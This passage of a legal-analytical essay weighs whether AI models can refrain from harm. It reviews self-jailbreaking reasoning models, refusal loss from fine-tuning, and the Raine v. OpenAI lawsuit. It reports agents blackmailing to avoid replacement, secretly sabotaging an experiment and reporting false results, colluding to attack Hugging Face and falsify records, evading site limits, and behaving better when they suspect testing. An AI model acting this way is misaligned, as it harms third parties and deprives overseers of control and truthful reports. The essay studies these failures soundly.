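*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed labelling of such reasoning. It gives one of 16 labels to each of the 56,931 sentences in 1,018 reasoning texts, which came from four models and contained harmful material. "Intent rationalization" means supposing that the user has a good motive, "refusal suppression" means recognising the need to refuse but continuing, and "performative safety" means adding a warning while still providing the harmful content. Human annotators labelled 691 sentences, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full collection using examples from their work.

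Kakkar and colleagues located, in each text, the first sentence that carried out the harmful task, for example by giving technical details. In 70 per cent of the texts with such a sentence, the five sentences before it contained neither a caution nor a justification. An argument may have appeared earlier, since the texts averaged 56 sentences, but this result counts against the idea that a model usually complies because of an argument it has just made.

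The labels also depend on hindsight. A statement that an act is illegal counts as "risk acknowledgement" if the model then refuses, but as "performative safety" if it then helps, so the label cannot prove that a warning was insincere. A court reading a model's reasoning after someone had been hurt would face the same temptation to interpret each sentence by its outcome.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether the reasoning changes the answer. They trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first token of reasoning in four open models. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier identified which was which 84 to 95 per cent of the time. The outcome was therefore largely predictable before the model had written any argument.

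Ri and colleagues then looked for places where the reasoning changed sides, from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance or the reverse. They cut the text off before and after each change and generated 100 answers from each point. Between 71 and 92 per cent of the changes had no significant effect on how often the model refused. When a change did have an effect, it was almost always in the direction of the new argument. So reasoning can alter the result, but much of it resembles an explanation for a choice the model was already likely to make. (These were not the models in which Yong and Bach measured the effect of each sentence, so the two results may both be right.)

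To find the point at which refusal fails, Yin and colleagues trained a detector to predict refusal from a model's activations. In poorly protected models, its score stayed high through the reasoning and fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Switching off a small number of the components that carry information between tokens reduced harmful answers to below 10 per cent. If the score measures an intention to refuse, this looks like a failure of control, because the intention lasted until just before the answer. But they trained the detector on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so a high score may mean only that the subject is dangerous.

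Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a sharp drop at the other end, at the first token the model generates. In one eight-billion-parameter model, forcing the reasoning to begin with a one-token safety prefix, such as "Safety", cut harmful answers from 37 to 4 per cent. One word gives the model no new argument and no new information about the user, so it is hard to describe its effect as correcting a mistaken judgement.

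The evidence suggests that further training made these models more likely to help from the start. In some cases, the written argument then also lowered their estimate of harm. Morse's view fits those cases well, but it does not explain the general decline in refusals.

### Modifiers who weaken refusal without meaning to

The developers of s1.1 could not have found the problem by reading their training examples. Yong and Bach searched the examples for phrases common in self-jailbreaking, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none.

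Training for purposes other than reasoning can cause the same problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 ordinary instructions and answers, and its rate of harmful answers on another test rose from 6 to 75 per cent. The signal for refusal was still present in the model, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it. Copying the final layer's activations from a safe version of the model into a damaged one closed 97 per cent of the gap in their tendency to refuse. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics problems also weakens refusal substantially.

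A modifier's good intentions would help against an accusation of deliberate harm, but they are not a defence to a claim of negligence. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that harmless training data can damage a model's refusals, and a modifier could have discovered the damage by running a few hundred harmful prompts before release. A company that put such a model into a public chat service in 2025 would struggle to argue that nobody could have known. A court might expect less of academics who published a model for other researchers, particularly if they warned users that they had not tested its safety.

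The training method may also matter. Guo and colleagues found that updating only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save money, kept the rate of harmful answers at 2 per cent after 100 training examples. The rate was 45 per cent after 5,000 examples, so this method mostly delayed the damage.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, recommend reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for each correct answer. Their version maximises

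average reward − β × distance from the starting model

where a larger β keeps the model's behaviour closer to what it was before. Cho and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this training leaves the rate of safe answers unchanged if the kinds of response that solve problems are no more or less likely to be safe. Their experiments on mathematics and programming found that refusals survived.

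That condition does not always hold in practice. Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 whose further training used only reinforcement learning. A modifier who used only reinforcement learning could more plausibly claim to have taken care, but would still need to test the result.

### Whether a cheap repair counts as power to prevent harm

To make s1.1-7B safer, Yong and Bach added 50 examples from STAR-1 to the original thousand training problems and trained the Qwen model again from the start. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 requests with reasoning that applies safety policies to them. Harmful answers on StrongReject fell from 80.2 to 4.9 per cent, and the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics and science. The retraining was less effective against the deliberate tricks in WildJailbreak, where harmful answers fell from 90.7 to 19.7 per cent.

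Developers may also be able to repair a finished model without repeating its training. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to reduce harmful answers to zero after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 ordinary ones.

Such repairs can make a model worse in ways that a test of harmful prompts does not reveal. Ri and colleagues found that STAR-1 training reduced one Qwen3 model's compliance with a difficult set of harmful prompts from 87 to 41 per cent, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 6 to 46 per cent. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports a small drop in a score on hard science questions, from 49.2 to 47.5. Yong and Bach used far fewer safety examples and saw no loss of reasoning, but they did not report how often the repaired model refused harmless requests. A company that rejected the repair because it made a medical chatbot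 useless would have a better defence than one that never tried it.

A precaution is easier to demand when its price is low, but a particular party may still have lacked the power to take it. That party also needed access to the model's parameters, a reason to look for the defect and a remedy that existed at the time. The makers of s1.1 first described their method in January 2025, and the STAR-1 dataset did not appear until April, so they could not have used it at first. They could, however, have tested the model, written some safety examples of their own or published a warning.

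The modifier is usually the party most closely connected to the failure. It chose the training, had access to the parameters and could have added 50 examples at little expense. Whether the model lost control or changed its judgement matters little for this purpose, because the same training caused both problems and the same examples largely removed the harmful answers. Statutes may also impose duties on modifiers, regardless of how a court would rule on negligence.

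The original developer has less power to prevent this. Qwen refused nearly all the prompts when Alibaba released it, and a developer cannot recall parameters that anyone may download. Stronger safety training beforehand would not have reliably solved the problem either. Guo and colleagues gave one version of Llama 256 extra safety examples and another about 10,000, then trained both on the same 100 ordinary examples. Harmful answers rose from zero to 86 per cent in the first version and to 60 per cent in the second. The corresponding rates for Qwen were 72 and 68 per cent. A developer could warn modifiers and publish safety examples for them to include. If it knew how easily further training undoes refusal, failing to take these steps might count against it. Some developers are also modifiers. Microsoft made Phi-4-mini-reasoning, one of the models in Yong and Bach's tests, from its own Phi-4-mini,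 so it could not blame an outsider for the training.

A deployer chose which model to offer and could have tested it first, though it did not cause the loss of refusal. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can apply the 50-example repair itself. It can also monitor the reasoning, where a self-jailbreaking model's recognition of harm usually appears in plain words early enough to block the answer. Detectors would not need to identify the exact type of argument. In Kakkar and colleagues' tests, simple classifiers based on a model's activations scored above 0.85 out of 1 at distinguishing harmful sentences from safe ones, but no better than about 0.5 at sorting sentences among all 16 labels. A business that buys access to a model through another company may not see the full reasoning and would have to rely on someone else for the repair.

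## Agents that notice a restriction and carry on

An agent is a model that can use tools such as an email account or a web browser, so it can do harm itself instead of only telling a user how. Some agents have written in their reasoning that an act was unethical or out of bounds and then done it anyway. Researchers first saw this in simulations, and in 2026 it happened on other organisations' computers.

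### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models, including its own Claude models and models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each played "Alex", an assistant that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. The model learned from the emails that the company was changing direction and that an executive called Kyle Johnson would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that had the opposite goal. It also learned that Johnson was having an affair. Nobody told the model to blackmail him, but the researchers wrote the emails to make honest methods seem useless. Colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, and the rest of the board was out of reach.

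Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent and Qwen3-235B in 9 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick never did until the researchers changed the prompt slightly. In another scenario, where nobody threatened to replace the model but its goal conflicted with the company's, every model leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival, from 4 per cent of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100 per cent for three others. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, they saw one leak and no blackmail.

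The models often mentioned the ethical problem first. Grok 3 Beta wrote that using the affair was "risky and unethical", then added that it might be the most effective way to force a delay. DeepSeek-R1 listed the breach of confidentiality as a risk that national security outweighed. This reasoning weighs risks against benefits, and nothing in it resembles Webb's claim that he was unable to stop. If a human defendant had reasoned this way, duress would be a closer comparison than insanity, since the researchers had removed the alternatives. But Alex could still have done nothing and accepted its replacement, a much smaller loss than a getaway driver faces when his family is threatened.

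The researchers then added explicit rules against endangering people, using personal affairs as leverage and disclosing confidential information. Blackmail by Claude Opus 4 fell from 96 to 37 per cent, and its leaks fell from 96 to 75 per cent. The model could therefore follow a prohibition, but not reliably. Its behaviour also depended on its goal. In the scenario without a threat of replacement, Opus 4 leaked documents in 84 per cent of runs when its goal was individual autonomy, and in 2 per cent when its goal was to put ethical principles first. A deployer writes the rules and the goal, so it has some control over the outcome. Since Anthropic published these results, a deployer that relies on a written prohibition alone has had reason to expect failures.

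Anthropic had adjusted the scenarios to provoke two of its own models, so the rates do not predict how often agents would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

### What later models have done

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, and that the company says newer models no longer blackmail. This is good evidence that a developer can remove a particular failure once it knows about it, but weaker evidence about situations nobody has tested.

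Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer models in new simulations. In one, the model was a research agent at an AI company whose staff had overruled its objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. The other 11 models all sometimes interfered openly, but only Kimi K2.6 did so secretly, and only once. In one run, Gemini reasoned that staff would restart the experiment if it cancelled the job, so it secretly disabled the experiment and reported a normal result. When questioned directly, it wrote that it "actively hid my actions to avoid detection".

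In another simulation, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company hide a $35,000 payment to himself. It sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved and removed the payment from a record, but refused to falsify the board's minutes. It never wrote that it was concealing fraud, so it may not have recognised the problem at first. In a similar run, it recognised that the figure was misleading and refused to send it.

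Lynch and colleagues observe that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and proceeds. Distinguishing the two capacities therefore helps a developer decide what to repair, whether or not it helps a court assign blame.

### Claude on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of conduct on real systems. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and described the real-world impact as minimal.

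In the last two kinds of case, Claude met a restriction and found a way past it, so the restriction at least affected what it did. This doesn't show that Claude knew the way past was forbidden. A person who finds one entrance to a building blocked may innocently try another, but avoiding a fee is harder to do innocently. Anthropic withheld some details to protect the organisations involved, which limits what outsiders can conclude about Claude's understanding in each case.

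It is clearer that Anthropic could have prevented the conduct. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. It could have done this earlier, at least for tests that did not need real websites.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each agent had to obtain a hidden piece of data by using one specified flaw, but the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be attacked that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained private records before the company locked them out on 13 July.

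OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program. It also reports strong evidence that agents often recognised their conduct was unintended. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking. METR found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its assignment.

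Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's computers because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A fourth objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the third dropped the idea. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Some wrote that they had no way to do so, although they had not looked for one.

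The agent that dropped the email did so because another agent objected, without any threat or outside change to its activations. That is better evidence of an ability to refrain than the steering experiments provide. It also suggests that a clear objection to the attack itself might have stopped some of the other agents, though nobody tested this.

METR's evidence has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read most of the material. They checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for whether agents knew they were doing something unintended, so the check cannot show how many of the 700 knew. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the published account, but it did not pay METR for the work.

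### An evaluator at the elbow

For a model, the closest equivalent of the policeman at the elbow is the belief that someone is testing it. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. The model wrote that the situation was real in 21.4 per cent of 500 runs and that it was an evaluation in 64.8 per cent.

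In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied the same kind of belief in Qwen3-32B. They gave it 55 harmful requests about 500 times each and sorted the runs by what the model wrote about being tested. In the simulated research company, Lynch and colleagues also recorded when Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected it was being evaluated.

| Model and situation | What the model wrote about being tested | Result |
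|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, threatened with replacement | The situation is real | Blackmail in 55.1% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4, threatened with replacement | This is an evaluation | Blackmail in 6.5% of runs |
| Qwen3-32B, harmful requests | Nothing | Refusal in 34.7% of runs |
| Qwen3-32B, harmful requests | The user is testing its abilities | Refusal in 42.6% of runs |
| Qwen3-32B, harmful requests | The user is testing its safety | Refusal in 79.8% of runs |
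| Gemini 3.1 Pro, disputed experiment | Nothing | Secret sabotage in 4 of 8 runs |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, disputed experiment | This may be an evaluation | Secret sabotage in 7 of 12 runs |

The results for Claude Opus 4 are strong evidence against the claim that it could not refrain from blackmail. With the same emails and the same threat of replacement, it avoided blackmail in more than nine out of ten runs when it concluded that it was being tested. Brink and Nelkin's objection to the policeman test, that the officer is too strong an incentive, is weaker here because nobody threatened Claude with a penalty for blackmail.

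However, the researchers sorted runs by what the model wrote rather than assigning the beliefs, so something else in its reasoning may have produced both the belief and the restraint. A model's written reasoning may also be an inaccurate account of how it reached its answer. The Qwen comparison has the same weakness, and Zhuang and Aranguri chose requests that often led the model to mention testing. They also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning, which changed how often it complied, but their paper is inconsistent about which sentences made it comply more. The Gemini numbers are too small to show any effect.

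The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a harder case for the policeman test. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but they went ahead anyway. At least 20 per cent of those in METR's collection showed a clear interest in altering the record of what they had done, and about 7 per cent succeeded in falsifying small parts of it. Their failure to stop is poor evidence that they had lost control, because they could adjust their conduct to avoid a bad score, much as someone who hides evidence from an officer is responding to the officer. A court applying the policeman test literally might still conclude that the agents could not stop, because they continued while believing they were observed.

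### Whether the belief changes the task

A defender of the model could reply that believing it is being tested changes how the model understands the task, but not its ability to refrain. Similarly, a soldier who fires at a wooden figure on a range but holds fire in the street has the same self-control in both places.

This reply has two versions, which predict opposite results. If a model takes "evaluation" to mean that nobody can be hurt, it should blackmail more often in an evaluation, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much less often. If it takes the word to mean that an examiner wants to see whether it will behave, it should blackmail less, because restraint passes the test. Zhuang and Aranguri's results fit the second version. Qwen refused far more often when it thought the user was testing its safety than when it thought the user was testing its abilities, which would give it little reason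 to refuse.

So good behaviour in a test may reflect the model's prediction of what the examiner wants, and developers should not assume that it will continue in real use. But this doesn't support the claim that the model could not refuse, since it did refuse when it judged that the situation called for it. Its failure at other times looks more like a fault of judgement than an inability to refuse, as Morse would expect.

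Fortune (2026) reported that the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. The company found three incidents in which Claude had reached real systems, and later found a fourth. In each, the prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

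Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that all this was simulated. If it believed this, it would resemble the man who cuts a throat thinking he is slicing a loaf of bread, and its failure would be one of knowledge. Anthropic at first accepted roughly that explanation. In a fuller assessment in September 2026, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

The researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and edited the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Pursuing the task therefore seems to have partly caused the model's belief that it was in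 a simulation, much as the pharmacist's story about a lost prescription made it easier to hand over the drugs.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. When the researchers added clues that it had no permission, it attacked much less often. On Brink and Nelkin's scale, Opus 4.7 was closer to moderate responsiveness, at least to reasons about permission, while Mythos 5 showed little more than weak responsiveness to the risk of harming real people. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. But it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the one time it stopped is weak evidence that it can reliably restrain itself.

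### What the developers knew and could have withheld

OpenAI had warning that its agents might cross boundaries. According to METR, agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system on 26 June and were already using it to leave each other messages. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, fixed the weakness that had given agents administrator access and replaced the system with a fresh copy. It approved a restart on 7 July. Within a day of the new runs starting, agents were again exchanging messages through the same kind of system. OpenAI therefore knew about the administrator access before the restart, but it is unclear from these dates whether the staff who approved the restart also knew about the messages.

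California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This claim depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known, so the state need not prove that any agent understood right and wrong or could have stopped. Some statutes also bar a company from pleading that its AI acted autonomously. The events before the restart help the state's case, but OpenAI could answer that misuse of an internal system did not make an attack on another company predictable. A court would have to decide how similar the earlier warning needed to be.

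What the agents recognised matters to such a claim mainly because they wrote it down. They made little effort to hide their reasoning, so someone monitoring it might have discovered the attack in progress. But Anthropic found that its new monitors of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Its cyberattack classifiers, which act on what a model does, would have blocked that incident and the two others it examined closely.

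OpenAI had switched off similar classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol to measure the model's abilities. METR thought the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the attack, though it did not test this. Switching off such safeguards makes sense in a test of hacking skill, but it makes isolating the agents more important. OpenAI could also have denied the agents any shared system that let them communicate or reach the internet, removed the impossible tasks, and given the agents a way to report problems to staff. A reporting channel would have taken little effort to add, but there is little evidence that the agents would have used it.

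In the Anthropic incidents, control was divided between Anthropic and an outside partner that had built the tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two left the tests connected to the internet. Either company could have checked the connection before the runs began.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately opened the connection in its own trials of Mythos 5, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The Institute decided what the model could reach, but it had neither trained the model nor offered it to the public, so dividing responsibility only among developers, modifiers and deployers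 would leave it out.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had some reason to look for such a precaution before the incidents, because it had already reported milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models. But adding the classifier afterwards does not prove that a careful company would have done so sooner.

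## The flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

Classifiers might have blocked some of the agents' attacks, but the companies had not used them in those tests. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs allege that a classifier ran for months and that nobody acted on its warnings.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI disputes their central claim that ChatGPT caused his death, and they would have to prove their account at trial.

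According to the *First Amended Complaint*, which the parents' law firm, Edelson PC, prepared in October 2025, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that over the following months it discussed methods with him and offered to draft a note. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the sign hidden. On the last night he sent it a photograph of his preparations, and it answered his questions about them.

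### The replies, the scores and the staff

The parents' lawyers write that "OpenAI's systems" tracked the crisis as it happened. The phrase covers the model that wrote the replies, the classifier that scored the messages and the software that measured how long Adam spent online. None of these is a person, and each provides different evidence of what OpenAI knew.

The model's replies are the best evidence of harm recognition. On the last night, ChatGPT allegedly wrote "I know what you're asking" and continued to help. In March it had allegedly recognised a medical emergency in photographs of Adam Raine's injuries and continued the conversation. Its memory feature, which stores details about a user for later chats, had recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". The replies resemble those of the reasoning models that called a request harmful and then helped with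 it, except that here the user could read the words showing that recognition.

The classifier allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50 per cent confidence, including 23 above 90 per cent. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

A message from a worried friend might also score above 90 per cent, because the score rates the text and not the danger to its writer. The lawyers also cite an accuracy of "up to 99.8%" for self-harm content, but OpenAI's published results are much weaker for instructions on self-harm. According to the complaint, the classifier gave Adam's final photograph a score of 0 per cent, although the model's reply suggests that it correctly identified what the picture showed. A company relying on the classifier alone would have had no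 warning from that picture, but it would already have had months of earlier warnings.

The source of the scores is also uncertain. Claimants usually write a complaint before seeing the defendant's internal records. The Raines had the chats from their son's devices, so their lawyers may have produced the scores after his death by running the chats through OpenAI's free classifier. In that case, the scores would show how the classifier rates these messages, but the parents would still have to prove that OpenAI ran it at the time and kept the results.

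Other figures from the parents' side are hard to reconcile with the flags. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint for journalists, says Adam had 300 chats a day in April, 17 per cent of them containing self-harm language. That is more than 350 such chats a week, but only just over 20 messages a week were flagged. Either "self-harm language" covers far more than the classifier's category, or the classifier missed most of what it should have caught.

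The part of the complaint about the flags does not identify any employee who saw them. The lawyers write that a conversation-level analysis "would have revealed" the warning signs, which implies that OpenAI did not carry one out. They also write that OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if the parents had not searched their son's devices, which makes it less likely that anyone at the company had noticed.

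People may still have read some of the chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of letting workers at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. If a reviewer opened one of Adam's chats, the question of what OpenAI knew would be much simpler. But the service has hundreds of millions of users, so a review of millions of conversations could easily have missed him.

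The parents do allege that OpenAI executives knew emotional attachment to ChatGPT could endanger minors, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, the model Adam used. If so, people at OpenAI knew of a danger, but their knowledge was about a kind of user rather than Adam himself.

### Two changes to the rules

The amended complaint adds a claim that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards twice. The parents describe three versions of the self-harm rules in OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave, now called the Model Spec.

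| Date | What the guidelines told ChatGPT to do, according to the parents |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Refuse, for instance by writing "I can't answer that" |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users "feel heard and understood", never "change or quit the conversation", and avoid encouraging or enabling self-harm |
| 12 February 2025 | "Take extra care in risky situations" and "try to prevent imminent real-world harm", with self-harm no longer on the list of disallowed content |

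OpenAI made the May change five days before it launched GPT-4o, and the February change two months before Adam died. The parents say OpenAI wanted users to spend more time with ChatGPT. According to *News Alert*, the discovery changes their theory of the case "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

If this account is right, the comparison with Webb does not hold. A model that stays in a conversation because its developer trained it to stay has followed a rule, not failed to control itself. The people who wrote the rule controlled whether the model stayed.

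Deliberately changing a rule is different from intending to hurt anyone. OpenAI might have believed that a flat refusal leaves a desperate person alone. The parents' case for a worse motive rests partly on timing, and internal documents would be stronger evidence. Their description of the rules is also not entirely consistent. In one passage they say that OpenAI replaced refusal with an instruction to keep talking. In another they say that the Model Spec for GPT-4o "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources", but also instructed it to assume that users had good intentions. A rule against helping with self-harm is compatible with a rule against ending the conversation, although it may be hard for a model to follow both.

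The parents also point out that Adam's use rose after the February change, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. The change may have contributed, but so may his worsening state of mind, which could have increased both his use of ChatGPT and the share of his messages about self-harm.

The complaint's second explanation looks more like a failure of control. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote on its blog that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. The parents connect this with test results that OpenAI published in August 2025, in which GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on single prompts about self-harm instructions but 73.5 per cent in conversations with several turns. The longer tests may also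 have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole difference.

OpenAI wrote that it had learned about this weakness "over time", which leaves open whether it knew before April 2025. It could have found out by running longer tests before the launch, and that may be enough for negligence.

None of the claims in the lawsuit necessarily requires proof that OpenAI meant to cause harm. The parents are suing for strict product liability, negligence, unfair business practices, wrongful death and the losses Adam suffered before he died. Intent matters more for punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a defendant. California allows them for malice, which its Civil Code defines to include conscious disregard of other people's safety as well as intent to injure. The parents could therefore seek them without proving that anyone wanted Adam to come to harm, but they would need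 clear and convincing evidence of what people at OpenAI actually knew.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that, for years before he used it, he had several significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts. OpenAI said in a separate statement that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context.

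The 100 prompts to seek help are evidence of care, if the full transcripts confirm them. They make it harder to describe ChatGPT as indifferent to the danger or as programmed only to prolong the conversation. But they also support the parents' claim that the model recognised the crisis, since a service that repeatedly tells someone to seek help has detected that he may need it. Their value as a precaution depends on what ChatGPT did next, and is lower if it went on to answer a question about suicide methods.

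OpenAI further argues that Adam violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. A user who disguises his purpose may keep the chatbot from recognizing it, just as a pharmacist may not know he is helping with a suicide if a customer believably claims to need a dangerous drug for his farm. A company cannot easily prevent every such deception. But if the chatbot did write "I know what you're asking" on the last night, disguise does not explain that exchange. A company that expects teenagers to misuse its service may also have to protect them from foreseeable misuse, even if its terms forbid it.

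Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts may weaken the parents' case on causation without defeating it, because a death can have several causes and California law generally requires only that a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor. They also strengthen one part of the case, because a person who discloses a long history of suicidal thoughts gives the service more reason to be careful.

California law also uses the idea of an irresistible impulse in deciding whether a defendant caused a suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the state's Court of Appeal held that a defendant who was only negligent is liable for a suicide if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit it. The defendant is not liable if the person understood the act and had the power to control it, because the suicide is then an independent cause. A defendant who intended to cause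 serious mental distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, whether or not the person could have resisted.

A court that followed this rule would have to consider the victim's volitional capacity, and would face the difficulties of proof that Morse raises about defendants. Because of this rule, a claim of intentional misconduct could also help the parents, but an intention to keep a user talking is not an intention to cause him serious distress. The parents' better reply may be that *Tate* does not fit their case, because they accuse OpenAI of directly helping with the act as well as worsening Adam's state of mind.

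OpenAI could also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), where the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. The court was reluctant to impose a duty to prevent suicide on people who are not therapists and have no custody of the person. This would help OpenAI against the charge that it failed to rescue Adam, but less against the charge that its product made his death more likely, because that charge requires no special relationship.

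### The comparison with copyright

The parents argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations but chose not to. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the original complaint compared Adam's conversations with requests for copyrighted material, which ChatGPT blocks. The amended complaint gives the example of a user who asks for the full text of a book about OpenAI and is refused. It also quotes an explanation from a 2025 hearing in a copyright case against OpenAI that the system will stop when an answer presents certain risks, "even if it theoretically could" provide one.

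The comparison is effective evidence of OpenAI's priorities. According to the parents, the February 2025 guidelines still classed intellectual property as disallowed content but no longer classed self-harm that way. A jury might find it hard to accept a firmer rule for protecting a publisher's rights than for protecting a child's life.

The parents' examples show that OpenAI had the power to withhold a particular answer, but they don't show that it could end a conversation. The parents say that ChatGPT will refuse a request for copyrighted text "and stop the conversation", but when it declined to make an image of a public figure for Adam, it invited him to ask for something else.

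A suicidal crisis is also harder to recognise than a request for the full text of a named book, because it may become clear only from many messages over several weeks, while the request can be recognised from a single sentence. That difference would excuse some missed warnings, but it is a weak excuse for the 23 messages that allegedly scored above 90 per cent.

A stronger reply is that ending the conversation could have done harm. Nobody is in danger when a chatbot refuses to copy out a book, but a boy who has called the chatbot his lifeline might take its sudden silence as another rejection when he most needs a response. He might turn to a website that encourages suicide, or learn to hide his thoughts so that the chatbot would keep responding. Once the conversation had ended, the chatbot also could not direct him to a helpline.

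These are good reasons against an automatic cut-off, but they do not justify answering questions about methods. OpenAI could have trained the model to withhold that information and keep talking with Adam about how he felt. It could have shown him crisis resources, passed the conversation to a trained person or, because he was a minor, tried to reach his parents. But staff would then read private conversations, some alarms would be false, and a teenager who expected a call to his parents might say nothing. The parents' complaint mentions helpful resources and human review as well as termination, so their argument does not depend on ending the conversation automatically.

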